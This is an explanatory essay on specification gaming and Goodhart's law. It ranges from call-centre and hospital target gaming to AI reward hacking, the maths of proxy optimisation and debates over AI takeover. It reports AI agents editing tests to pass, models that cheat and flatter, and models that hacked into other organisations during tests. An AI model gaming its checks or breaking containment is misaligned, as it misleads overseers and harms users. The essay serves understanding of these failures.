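# Are the safety problems of optimising systems hypothetical or already here?

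## What the dispute is about

An optimising system is a trained model, an algorithm or an organisation that adjusts its behaviour to raise a measured score. In an invented example, a company runs a call centre and wants callers to get their problems solved. It can't easily measure that, so it pays staff a bonus for each call they close. Within a month the staff are closing 50% more calls, but they do it by passing hard cases to another department, marking dropped lines as closed calls and hanging up on anyone who takes too long. The intended aim is what the people who set the target wanted, in this case solved problems. The objective, or specification, is the target as the company wrote it down, coded it or measured it, in this case the bonus rule. The number of closed calls is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an aim that is hard to measure. The result is a specification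 failure, because the call centre pursued its objective and the intended aim suffered where the two differed.

The fault in the call centre could occur without a computer. Some AI researchers fear the same fault in machines far more capable than any call centre, where they think it could do irreversible harm. Some of their critics reply that the fault is already common in software, markets, schools and hospitals, and deserves attention there first. Other critics regard the present cases as ordinary breakdowns or poor management, and think we can learn little from them about machines that do not exist yet.

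How far a proxy misleads depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for ways to raise its score. If the bonus had been tiny, the staff might have gone on answering calls much as before. Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target for control.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes between what a designer wants (the ideal specification), what the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system then does (the revealed specification). In one example, managers want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year, and employees attend but mostly ignore it. In another, a captive dolphin in Mississippi earned fish for bringing trash to its handler, so it stored the trash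 in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, one fish at a time. The dolphin's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system games the reward signal that its developers use to train it, or carries over such habits from that training.

### From paperclips to cleaning robots

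The best-known example in the dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The programmers meant well but made a big mistake in its goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It also resists every attempt to change its goal and has the power to win, whereas a call centre can't stop the company from rewriting the bonus rule.

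Bostrom called the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of current automation, and he warned against predicting its arrival by extrapolating from earlier technologies. He did not offer the paperclip story as an extension of familiar failures. On that view, even many documented call-centre failures are little evidence for or against the danger from paperclip machines.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in early 2015. He told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he could not see a productive way to work on it now. He saw no realistic path from existing software to the kind people feared, and he thought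 human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He was more worried about people losing their jobs. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference a year later and said he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

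Ng's objection does not quite address Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom's paperclip machine does what its programmers wrote and need not be evil or conscious. Ng's point that superintelligence was far off is a reason against spending effort on it in 2015, though he relied on the translation software of that year to make it. The point does not settle whether the software of 2015 was already pursuing badly chosen objectives.

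*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) offered an answer to the complaint that nobody knew how to work on the problem. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, conceded that talk of superintelligent agents can become speculative and imprecise, and wrote that nobody needs such scenarios to discuss accidents. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

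Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective leaves vases out. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its vision. A designer might notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, which the robot then pours down the drain. In other cases the designer can recognise good work but can't practically inspect it often, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The same taxonomy also includes accidents that aren't specification failures, where the objective is right but the learning goes wrong, as when the robot tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

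Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the problem did little damage in 2016. They described an ad-placement algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes those ads more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which ads are useful. Engineers can catch such a loop in testing, or replace the system when results turn bad, losing some revenue. The researchers expected worse from more complicated reward functions and from agents that act over long periods. Their expectation was informed, but they had no measurements of such agents.

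They also addressed the suspicion that a bad objective just reflects an incompetent designer. They replied that the same causes recur across very different systems. A robot sees only part of the office, and a complicated program has more bugs to exploit, so even a careful designer will struggle to write the right objective. This reply matters because if each bad objective is just one designer's mistake, a collection of them can't support any forecast.

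### The reply from systems in use

The cleaning robot was hypothetical, and Raji and Dobbe (2024) thought that mattered. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they complained that few researchers had checked such taxonomies of safety problems against real deployments and disasters, and they matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases.

Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes as examples of accidents that arise while a system is still learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the safety operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check on operators but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe stressed the American crash investigators' finding of an "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side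 of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too heavily.

An example cited for the problem of objectives that are hard to check comes from medicine. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an oncology adviser that used IBM's Watson software. Privacy law prevented the software from using patient records, so it drew on official guidelines and published studies. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer because of results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, Watson did not change its recommendations. The project closed before any physician relied on the tool to treat a patient.

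Raji and Dobbe concluded that the reported causes of such failures are rarely technological malfunctions. They lie in how companies, operators and other affected people deal with the system, and a vocabulary built around the designer's control of a reward function does not cover them. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

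The paper describes itself as an initial investigation, and a few cases that two authors picked to fit three definitions cannot show how common any kind of failure is. Its findings are still awkward for both sides. Deployed AI had already killed people while theorists were discussing hypothetical examples such as broken vases. Yet neither crash involves a machine that pursued its objective too literally. In the Uber crash, the software failed to recognise a person, and the company failed to monitor the employee who was meant to watch the road. It is much easier to show that AI in use has caused harm than to show that its objective was wrongly specified.

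### The revival of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the first author of the 2016 paper, now runs the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. He warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to complete a task through a series of actions. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models hacked into other organisations during tests.

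In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, published in The New Indian Express, an Associated Press reporter traced the fear that AI will take control back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that it eventually would. The reporter asked how reasonable that fear was in 2026 and answered, "No one knows." The story cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report on loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. According to the report, current systems show early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could cause loss of control.

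### Three claims

People on all sides often conflate three claims. Claim A is that specification failures occur now, in systems that people use. Claim B is that these failures share a mechanism with the failures people fear in advanced AI. Claim C is that the current failures are evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, accepts A and doubts C. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he blamed the summer's break-ins on companies that train models on imperfect metrics, such as user approval and task completion, and so produce models that cheat and flatter. But he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. These two views are consistent. For example, a call-centre manager who has watched her staff game the bonus has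 good reason to believe A. If callers complained and a new bonus rule fixed the worst of it, she might also fairly conclude that people catch specification failures in time.

To support B, someone has to show that the same process operates in both places: a search for higher scores finds the gap between objective and aim, and a harder search exploits more of it. The call centre is a doubtful parallel even here, because its staff know what the company wants and ignore it for money, whereas a trained model may have little information about the aim except its score. Experiments can provide evidence on B to the extent that their findings hold outside the study, which is called external validity.

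C also requires the premise that some future system will be impossible to correct when its objective turns out to be wrong. Failures that people noticed and repaired do not establish this premise, and if anything they are slight evidence against it. Those who accept the premise reply that repair gets harder as systems grow more autonomous. Rudner and Toner, for instance, expected specification problems to do little major harm in simple, closely bounded applications and to "begin to bite" in complex ones. How far to trust such forecasts is also disputed. Newsbeast's *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, a Greek survey of expert opinion from the same autumn, contrasts the views of Evan Hubinger and Heidy Khlaaf. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of human extinction through AI within a decade above 10%. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects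 that nobody can at present verify or refute such scenarios scientifically.

Someone can also care very little about A and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Bostrom's 2003 argument, for example, is based entirely on what a superintelligence would be able to do.

### How to tell a specification failure from other faults

If the call centre's telephone software crashes and nobody can close a call, that is a malfunction, meaning that the system fails to do what its objective requires. In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan contrast ordinary software, which usually fails by freezing or crashing, with AI agents, which increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways nobody wanted. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might edit the tests.

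Suppose instead that the staff get hold of a supervisor's password and enter closed calls that never took place. This is a containment failure, in which the limits around a system (permissions, network barriers, supervision) do not hold. It is also a specification failure, because the staff broke in to raise the count. The OpenAI break-in of July 2026 was both kinds of failure, which helps to explain why two professions read it so differently. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis in getting models to pursue what people intend, while security specialists mostly saw a company that had skipped basic precautions.

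Misuse is different again, because the harm comes from what the user wants. If a fraudster hires the call centre to cheat pensioners, the staff may do exactly what their client wants. In 2025, Anthropic reported a case of misuse in which hackers used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

Most cases can be classified by asking what the objective was, whether the system increased it, whether the intended aim suffered, and whether the harm came from pursuing the objective or from some other fault.

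The objective has to come from a document, a line of code or a pay scheme that existed before the harm. Otherwise an analyst could claim that any misbehaving system's real objective was whatever it did, and find specification failures everywhere. If the system's score on that objective did not rise, it more likely malfunctioned.

The intended aim is harder to identify, because it depends on whose aim counts. Rudner and Toner treated social media feeds that promote extremist material as misspecified, since the companies would "presumably" want engagement without radicalised users. But Raji and Dobbe argued that those who control a system sometimes knowingly choose goals that hurt other people. If a company gets the engagement it sought and outsiders are harmed, the harm is real, but the objective still matches what the company intended.

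One way to tell where the harm came from is to ask whether it would have shrunk if the system had pursued its score less hard. The call centre's staff would have hung up on fewer people if their bonus had been smaller. Uber's software would not have been better at recognising the pedestrian if it had searched less hard for a higher driving score. The ad-placement loop does meet all four conditions, and the damage was some lost revenue.

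## What theory says about optimising a proxy

Charles Goodhart, an economic adviser at the Bank of England, made the remark behind Goodhart's law while discussing the money supply at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so in the early 1970s they looked for something else they could control. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed troublesome and "at times unhappy".

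In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account posted online, Goodhart recalled that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might have weakened any of them, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. So he told the conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later said in an interview for Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

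The version most people know comes from Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had said only that the relationship between two things, money and inflation, tends to collapse. Strathern's version leaves out the second quantity and presents the failure as certain. In the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies objects that plenty of measures survive as targets. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. On Davies's reading, the trouble comes from targeting one quantity in the hope of changing another, although people can also game a target that measures the right thing.

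A numerical target is therefore evidence of a specification failure only if it is a proxy for something else, as the call centre's count of closed calls is.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that people tend to lump together.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the aim plus some noise. A firm that hires the highest scorers on a test gets able people, but also people who were lucky that day. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because any inexact metric contains some error and a high score is partly a sign of high error.

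The extremal variant arises when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but fails outside it. Suppose a diner notices that £40 meals in his town are better than £20 meals. He concludes that price indicates quality and books the most expensive meal he can find, but most of its price pays for gold leaf and the view.

In the causal variant, the person in charge changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the aim. In a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, hypothetical policymakers want fewer births. They know that people who buy rings tend to marry and people who marry tend to have children, so they restrict ring sales. People marry without rings and have children anyway.

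The adversarial variant requires other people with their own goals. Oliver Braganza of the University of Bonn describes a rat plague in colonial Hanoi in *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). The French government paid residents for each rat tail they handed in. Soon tailless rats were running through the city, presumably because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

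Like the rat example, the call centre involves an opponent, because its staff knowingly game the bonus. The regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms don't require one. A program that searches for high scores can run into all three even if it contains no information about the aim and nothing anyone would call a motive.

The variants also differ in how much damage they do. Regressional error alone makes results disappointing rather than harmful.

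### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose an employer wants to hire the most able people from a very large pool of applicants. Ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer sees only a test score, which equals ability plus an error. The error follows the same bell curve and is independent of ability, so it accounts for half the variation in scores, and the best estimate of anyone's ability is half their score.

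If the employer hires the top 1% by score, the new staff have an average score of about 3.77 and an average ability of about 1.88, which will disappoint an employer who took the scores at face value. They are still much abler than the average applicant, and hiring the top 1% by ability itself would have raised the average to only about 2.67. Stricter selection by score raises ability further, to an average of about 2.38 for the top 0.1%.

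So a gap between proxy and aim does not imply that optimising the proxy does harm, or even that anyone should stop. Predicting disaster from Goodhart's law requires a further assumption about the proxy's error.

Now add a fault in the marking software that gives 100 extra points to one applicant in every thousand, at random.

| Share of applicants hired | Average ability, no fault | Average ability, with the fault |
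|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

An employer who hires one applicant in ten will hardly notice that the software marked some tests wrongly. If the employer uses the same test to hire one in a thousand, the only people hired will be those whose tests were marked wrongly, and they will be no better than applicants chosen at random. An employer who has a good year hiring 1% of applicants and then tightens the rule to one in a thousand therefore loses the entire gain from using the test.

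*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. (In symbols, e^(tx) · Pr(error > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0.) The marking fault is only a crude stand-in for such an error, because heavy-tailed errors have no maximum size, whereas an employer who set the bar well above 100 points would again be choosing the abler people among the wrongly marked.

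Their theorem assumes that the error is independent of the aim, and that the aim has a finite average and sufficiently lighter tails than the error. The error must also meet a slightly stronger condition than having heavy tails, which the common heavy-tailed distributions do. Under these assumptions, as the bar rises, the average aim among the selected applicants falls back to the average of the whole pool. A very high score can come from great ability, a huge error, or a moderate amount of both, and at high enough scores a huge error is by far the most likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though selection only fails to improve the average and doesn't lower it.

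They also proved the opposite result for errors whose tails shrink fast enough, as a bell curve's do. If the aim has no upper limit and the error is independent of it, stricter selection raises the aim's average value without bound.

#### The same problem in training chatbots

Kwa and colleagues studied a common way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements of answers and use them to build a reward model, a program that predicts how people would judge a new answer. They then train the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. Because the predictions contain errors, they also penalise the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same outputs. They hope the predicted ratings will be reliable as long as the chatbot stays close to its original behaviour.

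With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can't guarantee this. Take a chatbot that behaves as before almost all the time but, with probability c/t, gives an answer whose reward exceeds some huge number t. Its average reward rises by about c, however rare these answers are. The penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows, because with heavy tails such answers weren't very improbable for the original chatbot. The chatbot can therefore score arbitrarily high without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues proved that such chatbots exist but not that training would find one, and they thought it more likely that it wouldn't.

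They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each of two open models of modest size, and 16,000 strings from a working chatbot with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would raise a chatbot's average reward by less than 0.03 and greatly increase its drift. The catastrophic case does not seem to apply to these reward models, although nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

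More optimisation should give better results when errors are light-tailed and independent of the aim, but laboratory experiments had already found that usefulness falls when training on a reward model goes on too long. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the aim. In a hiring version of their example, the test is exact for weak and strong applicants but erratic for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of ability and have light tails, yet a strict enough employer will hire almost only middling applicants whom the test has overrated.

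### Dividing effort between two tasks

Selection leaves the applicants as they were. The staff of the call centre changed what they did, and a different model brings this out.

A worker divides 10 units of effort between task a, which the employer measures, and task b, which the employer does not. The value of the work is √a + √b, so both tasks matter equally and each brings diminishing returns. The worker starts with 1 unit on a and 9 on b, for a value of 4.0. The employer then introduces a bonus for a, and the worker begins to shift effort to it.

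The bonus at first raises the value, which peaks at 4.47 when effort is evenly split, at a = 5. After that the value falls while the measured score keeps rising. It is back to 4.0 at a = 9, and moving the last unit brings it down to 3.16. That last unit lowers the value by more than the earlier shift to an even split raised it, because it removes the only effort still going into b. The value falls even though nobody has lied and the employer measures task a without error.

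Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal designs incentives for an agent but can observe the agent's actions only imperfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats writing reward functions for AI as a closely related problem and cites Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper, the classic treatment of work with several tasks. The two-task example shows why strong incentives can backfire in such work. Suppose the worker finds both tasks equally tiring and cares only about money once a bonus is on offer. If every unit of *a* earns a bonus, the worker puts all 10 units into *a* and produces a value of 3.16. A flat wage gives no reason to favour either task, and a conscientious worker who is paid one and splits the day evenly produces 4.47. The argument depends on the worker being willing to do some work without a bonus, and on the two tasks competing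 for the same effort. If doing *a* well also improved *b*, the bonus would do less harm or none.

The obvious remedy, rewarding b as well, is routinely impossible according to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). People who write contracts fail to foresee every circumstance that affects the contract's value, and some terms cost too much to enforce. Designers of AI rewards face similar limits, since some learning problems have no known solution and engineers can successfully deploy only some kinds of reward. The paper advises researchers to assume that the gap between reward and aim is permanent and to design around it. This supports the claim by Amodei and colleagues that bad objectives are more than careless designers' mistakes.

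### When the decline has to happen

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually does harm. They describe the world by a list of attributes. A person wants more of every attribute but can put only some of them into the objective. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot then increases the objective as far as possible.

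If the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. In the two-task example, this is the point where b reaches zero.

Their main theorem shows that, under two conditions, the robot eventually drives value below any given level, whatever method it uses and whichever attributes the person chose to include. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must either exhaust the available resources or push value below any given level. (Formally, the set of feasible states above each level of value is compact.) Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. Second, at least one attribute the person left out must have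 a sufficiently low floor.

An imaginary recommendation system illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective. A limit on the sum of the squares of all four represents users' finite attention. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends below where it started, whichever two attributes the designers choose. The numbers are invented, so the example shows how the model behaves and is not evidence about any actual platform.

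The loss from optimising a proxy depends partly on how far the optimiser can push down the things its objective leaves out, a limit that usually gets too little attention. In the two-task example, the worker can neglect b but can't push it below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. The loss could be unlimited only if the worker could do unlimited damage to b. Call-centre staff can do little worse to callers than ignore them, while Bostrom's paperclip machine could use them as raw material. Within this model, the same mathematics describes the call centre and the superintelligence, and a large part of the difference in outcome comes from this limit.

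In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Neth accepts the theorems but doubts that they capture what goes wrong. In Neth's example, total value is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. A planner who maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of about 4.25. This is worse than the starting total of 6 if the world began with 3 of each good, but better than the starting total of 4 if it began with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one is a harm and the other an improvement.

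Neth also finds the condition too demanding because it excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible level. A proxy can lead people astray even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds when the best feasible state keeps at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, but it may still be better than doing nothing. The stronger one, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were.

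The worker who starts with 1 unit on a and 9 on b satisfies Actual Balance, since the value falls from 4.0 to 3.16. But a worker who had been putting 1 unit into each task and idling for the rest of the day would start with a value of 2, and a bonus for a would eventually raise it to 3.16, even with b abandoned. A crude target that would harm a well-run office can therefore improve a badly run one. People who report that targets worked and those who report damage may both be right about the places they know.

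Neth's results concern the long run, and neither they nor the original theorems show how soon the decline begins. The model also leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, so it doesn't cover cases like the rat farmers. It treats an AI system as maximising a function, a disputed description that Neth adopts for the sake of argument. Neth still expects proxy failure to matter more for AI than for individual people, because developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and deploy them on a large scale.

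### What keeps proxy failure in bounds

The theorems apply to an objective that is set once and never changed. Few employers work that way, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the result changes when the person can intervene. One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute missing from the objective, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult, because the set of things the robot must avoid affecting is unknown and presumably large.

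Their other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes where a small change matters most. They proved that this produces steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react, and leaves people able to change its objective. The call centre meets the last condition, but Bostrom's paperclip machine does not. If the robot can waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

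Neth replies that the revision scheme assumes away the difficulty, because knowing which attributes matter most at the margin requires being able to measure all of them, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers a more modest rule: pursue the best available proxy, watch whether things are improving, and stop when they get worse. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) suggested a similar strategy of early stopping in reinforcement learning, where Skalse and colleagues (2022) and others study proxy failure as reward hacking.

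Even this rule is hard to apply. The employer in the two-task example should stop at a = 5. Between 5 and 9 the value is falling but still higher than before the bonus, so an employer who compares this year with the year before the bonus will see an improvement and carry on. Neth adds that harm may show up late, and that a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster.

Braganza is more hopeful about checks that need no such watcher. He wrote a paper on proxy failure with Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Dakota McCoy for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, and told the University of Bonn that much of their work concerns what limits such failure. They hold that using a proxy always creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but that this pressure need not make the proxy useless. One of his examples is the peacock's tail, which may have begun as a useful sign of a male's fitness.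 Peahens preferred large tails, so tails grew until their disadvantages outweighed the advantage in mating. The growth then stopped, though by that point the tails were absurdly large.

Competition between firms can do the same job for managers. A firm fails if bad internal indicators lead it to make unusable products, so managers who know this monitor their indicators. A call centre will soon learn of problems with its bonus rule if callers can switch to a competitor, but it may not if it handles calls for the region's only water company. Braganza also points out that profit is itself a proxy. Standard theory treats it as a measure of welfare, but he cites ecological damage as a reason to doubt that maximising it serves welfare in the long term. Competition therefore keeps a firm's internal targets in check only as far as its profit depends on them, and gives no protection where profit and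 welfare diverge.

He also recommends using several proxies that measure different sides of the goal, and adding another when something unexpected gets worse. Each new measure takes time and staff, and he worries about institutions that spend so much on monitoring that too little remains for their original purpose. Neth would add that several proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

### What the mathematics leaves open

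All these results show what follows if certain conditions hold. They give some support to the claim that present and future failures share a mechanism, since the arithmetic of the two-task example is the same whether a clerk, a company or a program is raising the score. They don't show how often the conditions hold, which has to be checked in each case. Someone would have to study a particular office to learn whether it was well balanced before the bonus, or a particular reward model to learn whether its errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues had to sample thousands of strings to get even a tentative answer about heavy tails.

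Theory also leaves open the size of the harm. Suppose that in the two-task example the measured task matters three times as much, so that the value is 3√a + √b. The worker who starts with 1 unit on a now begins at a value of 6. Pursuing the bonus until b is abandoned raises the value to 9.49, while the best possible division of effort would give 10. Value still declines after a = 9, and Neth's Minimal Balance still holds, but no sensible employer would give up the bonus to avoid losing that last half point. Only the weight on the measured task has changed, and no theorem supplies that weight. Finding it in a real workplace means measuring the task that the employer left out of the bonus because it was too hard to measure.

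## Schools, hospitals and firms run by targets

Researchers have sometimes measured what a target left out. To do this well, they need a second measure that the people under the target could not manipulate, and a comparison with similar people who had no such target. The stories people usually tell about targets lack these checks, and few studies of real institutions have both.

### Chicago's answer sheets

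Until 1996 the Chicago public schools used a standardised test mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was doing. Then a new chief executive, Paul Vallas, attached consequences to it. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached national norms in reading. If it failed to improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Students in the third, sixth and eighth grades needed minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up to the next grade.

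Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how many teachers and administrators cheated on this test, for example by altering students' answers. They had each student's answer to each question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, but they did not have the answer sheets, so they could not check for erasures. Instead, they looked for two signs of cheating in the answers.

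One sign that a teacher has cheated is a jump in test scores that doesn't last. "Rotten Apples" ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain this year, and again by the same students' gain the year after, then calculated (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)². A higher total is more suspicious. A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. If a talented teacher produces the same jump and the students then make ordinary progress, ranking 0.50, the total is 1.15.

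Cheating also leaves a trace in the answers themselves. A teacher cheating in a hurry changes the same run of questions for many students, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance, given the students' backgrounds and their scores in other years. It isn't surprising if ten very bright students all get the first five questions right, because those are usually easy. But if fifteen students in a weak class all get the last five right, somebody probably helped them. Three other measures detected subtler patterns, such as students who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

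Either trace can occur without cheating, but the two rarely occur together in ordinary classes, and Jacob and Levitt based their estimate on this. They took classes with moderately suspicious answers, between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and measured how often those classes also had a jump that didn't last. They then projected that relationship to the classes with the most suspicious answers and counted how many more had such a jump than expected. The method assumes that, without cheating, the relationship would have been the same in those classes. Nobody can check that directly, but the excess disappeared when Jacob and Levitt shuffled students into imaginary classes.

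Between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of four tests in a given year, depending on the cutoff used to flag cheating. The researchers summarise this as a minimum of 4 to 5%, and their tests of the method support calling it a minimum. When they simulated cheating by correcting three answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it still missed the cheating in more than 40% of cases. The method wrongly flagged good teaching that produced gains of that size only 2% of the time.

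In spring 2002 the city let them test the method on new data. They picked classes from that year's results, and a few weeks later the students sat another test under conditions that ruled out cheating by staff. The reading results, in the test's own units, were:

| Classes | Gain since 2001, ordinary test | Gain since 2001, supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 |
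| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Normal answers, large gains | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

This is unusually good evidence that the cheating was real, but it also makes it harder to say who was harmed. Students in the first group had learned about as much as students in the random classes, so there is no sign that cheating had displaced teaching. Students in the second group had learned much less, and the altered answers hid how little they had learned.

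It is less certain how much of the cheating the new policy caused. The 4 to 5% is an average that includes years before 1996, when little depended on the test. After the reforms, cheating rose in weak classes. For a class one standard deviation below average, each of the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. Stronger classes, which had little to fear, showed no significant change, and the average effect over all classes was too small to distinguish from chance. Jacob and Levitt also had no city without the reforms for comparison. Cheating was more common where it was easier, too. Teachers who gave the test to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat, and classes that mixed two grades, and so needed two sets of answers, were 65% less likely. The threat was also fairly remote, since the city did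 not close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years.

Chicago's schools had a written target, and staff cheated to raise the score, more often where the pressure was greater. The study can't show whether children were worse off under the policy. Jacob and Levitt cite several other studies suggesting that such policies raise achievement, and they present cheating as a drawback to weigh against that benefit.

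### English hospitals

In 2001 the government began to rate every part of the National Health Service (NHS) in England from zero to three stars. The ratings drew on about 50 measures, including a few key targets such as waiting times. Managers with poor results could lose their jobs, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

The reported figures improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Once the ratings included a target of 75%, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

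*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gathers evidence of how some of this happened. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to come in under eight minutes, which left a spike in the records at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others had to move patients from trolleys to beds within twelve hours, so they put the trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to its own incident forms, the delays caused 25 cases of lost vision over two years, which is probably an undercount.

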